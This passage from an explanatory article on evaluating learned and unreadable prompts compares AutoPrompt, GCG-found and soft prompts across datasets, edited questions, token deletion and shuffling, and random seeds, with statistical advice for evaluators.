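This is good evidence of elicitation, because the search used the correct answers only to select from about 100 instructions, which leaves very little room for answers to leak into the prompt. Some of the gain may come from fixing a problem with the output, though. With a standard instruction to reason step by step, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33% of the MATH500 problems, while Hou and colleagues got 59% from a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters. Batorski and colleagues also report that their prompts depend heavily on the model and benchmark, so a prompt may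 not work on others even if it is written in fluent English.

### New datasets and altered questions

Researchers usually test learned prompts on held-out questions from the same dataset, which may share quirks with the training examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) used AutoPrompt on two datasets for the same task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt was trained on 200 examples using RoBERTa-large, another BERT-era model.

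Accuracy on CommitmentBank was 68.3% with prompts learned from that dataset but 42.9% with prompts learned from MNLI. On MNLI, the two sets of prompts scored 37.7% and 36.1%, so accuracy had little room to fall. Fine-tuning also transferred poorly. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 95.1% on CommitmentBank after training on it but 43.8% after training on MNLI.

Ishibashi and colleagues also had people edit the second sentence in 100 pairs. In one pair, the first sentence mentions a family's "eldest boy" and the second says the family only had daughters. Changing the second to say the family "did not have sons" keeps the contradiction, while changing it to "had a boy" removes it.

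| Method, tested on CommitmentBank | Original pairs | Edited, same label | Edited, new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 54.5% | 55.5% | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a hand-written prompt | 95.5% | 93.0% | 41.8% |

AutoPrompt has been described as the more robust method because its accuracy fell less. But its accuracy started much lower, and both methods ended at about the same level when the label changed. The smaller relative drop is therefore little reason to prefer AutoPrompt's prompts, which barely worked even before the change.

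Newer soft prompts have done better on different data in at least one case. Janusko and colleagues' toxicity prompts also helped on a separate hate speech dataset.

### Deleting and reordering tokens

The order of the tokens in an unreadable prompt affects how well it works. When Ishibashi and colleagues shuffled the ten trigger tokens, accuracy on CommitmentBank fell from 68.3% to 54.2%. Deleting a single token lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points, depending on its position. Shuffling the hand-written prompt lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, but this isn't a fair comparison, because that prompt was used with a fine-tuned model that hardly relied on it and was still 94.6% accurate with the whole prompt deleted.

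Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, ran similar tests on newer models with up to 12 billion parameters. Using a version of GCG, they found 208 ten-token prompts that each made the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia write a particular sentence. They could remove at least one token from 73% of these prompts without changing the output, but they could almost never remove the last token. The search has to fill all ten places, so some of the tokens are probably padding.

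Shuffling the remaining tokens destroyed nearly all resemblance to the original sentence. Shuffling had the same effect on ordinary English prompts, so sensitivity to order is not unique to gibberish. In those English prompts, 61% of the tokens could be deleted without changing the output. Melamed and colleagues measured changes in the whole range of likely responses. Their unreadable copies were less sensitive to order than the originals in Pythia, but more sensitive in Mistral.

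Evaluators should therefore record a prompt exactly, including its punctuation and spacing. Deleting tokens that make no difference also limits how much information the prompt could store.

### Differences between runs

Even with the same model, data and settings, two searches can find prompts of very different quality. *Your Model Already Knows* found such a large spread between random seeds that it advises treating differences of less than about one point on a single dataset as ties. Searches that use only the model's outputs vary too. On GSM8K, Batorski and colleagues' prompts gave Qwen3.5-27B an average of 92.0% over three runs, with a spread of 3.5 points.

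An evaluator who wants to find out whether a model can do a task can reasonably handle this variation by running several searches and keeping the best prompt, since one prompt that works without leaking answers is enough. But the evaluator has to choose that prompt on separate data and then test it on fresh questions. In *Your Model Already Knows*, for example, the trained prompts selected for Gemma-4-12B beat the unmodified model by 11.0 points on the data used to select them, but by only 0.8 on the test data.

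The average score over several runs is more informative than the best score for comparing two models. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The difference between two models with one run each then has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a five-point lead could easily be luck. With five runs per model, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 2.2 points.
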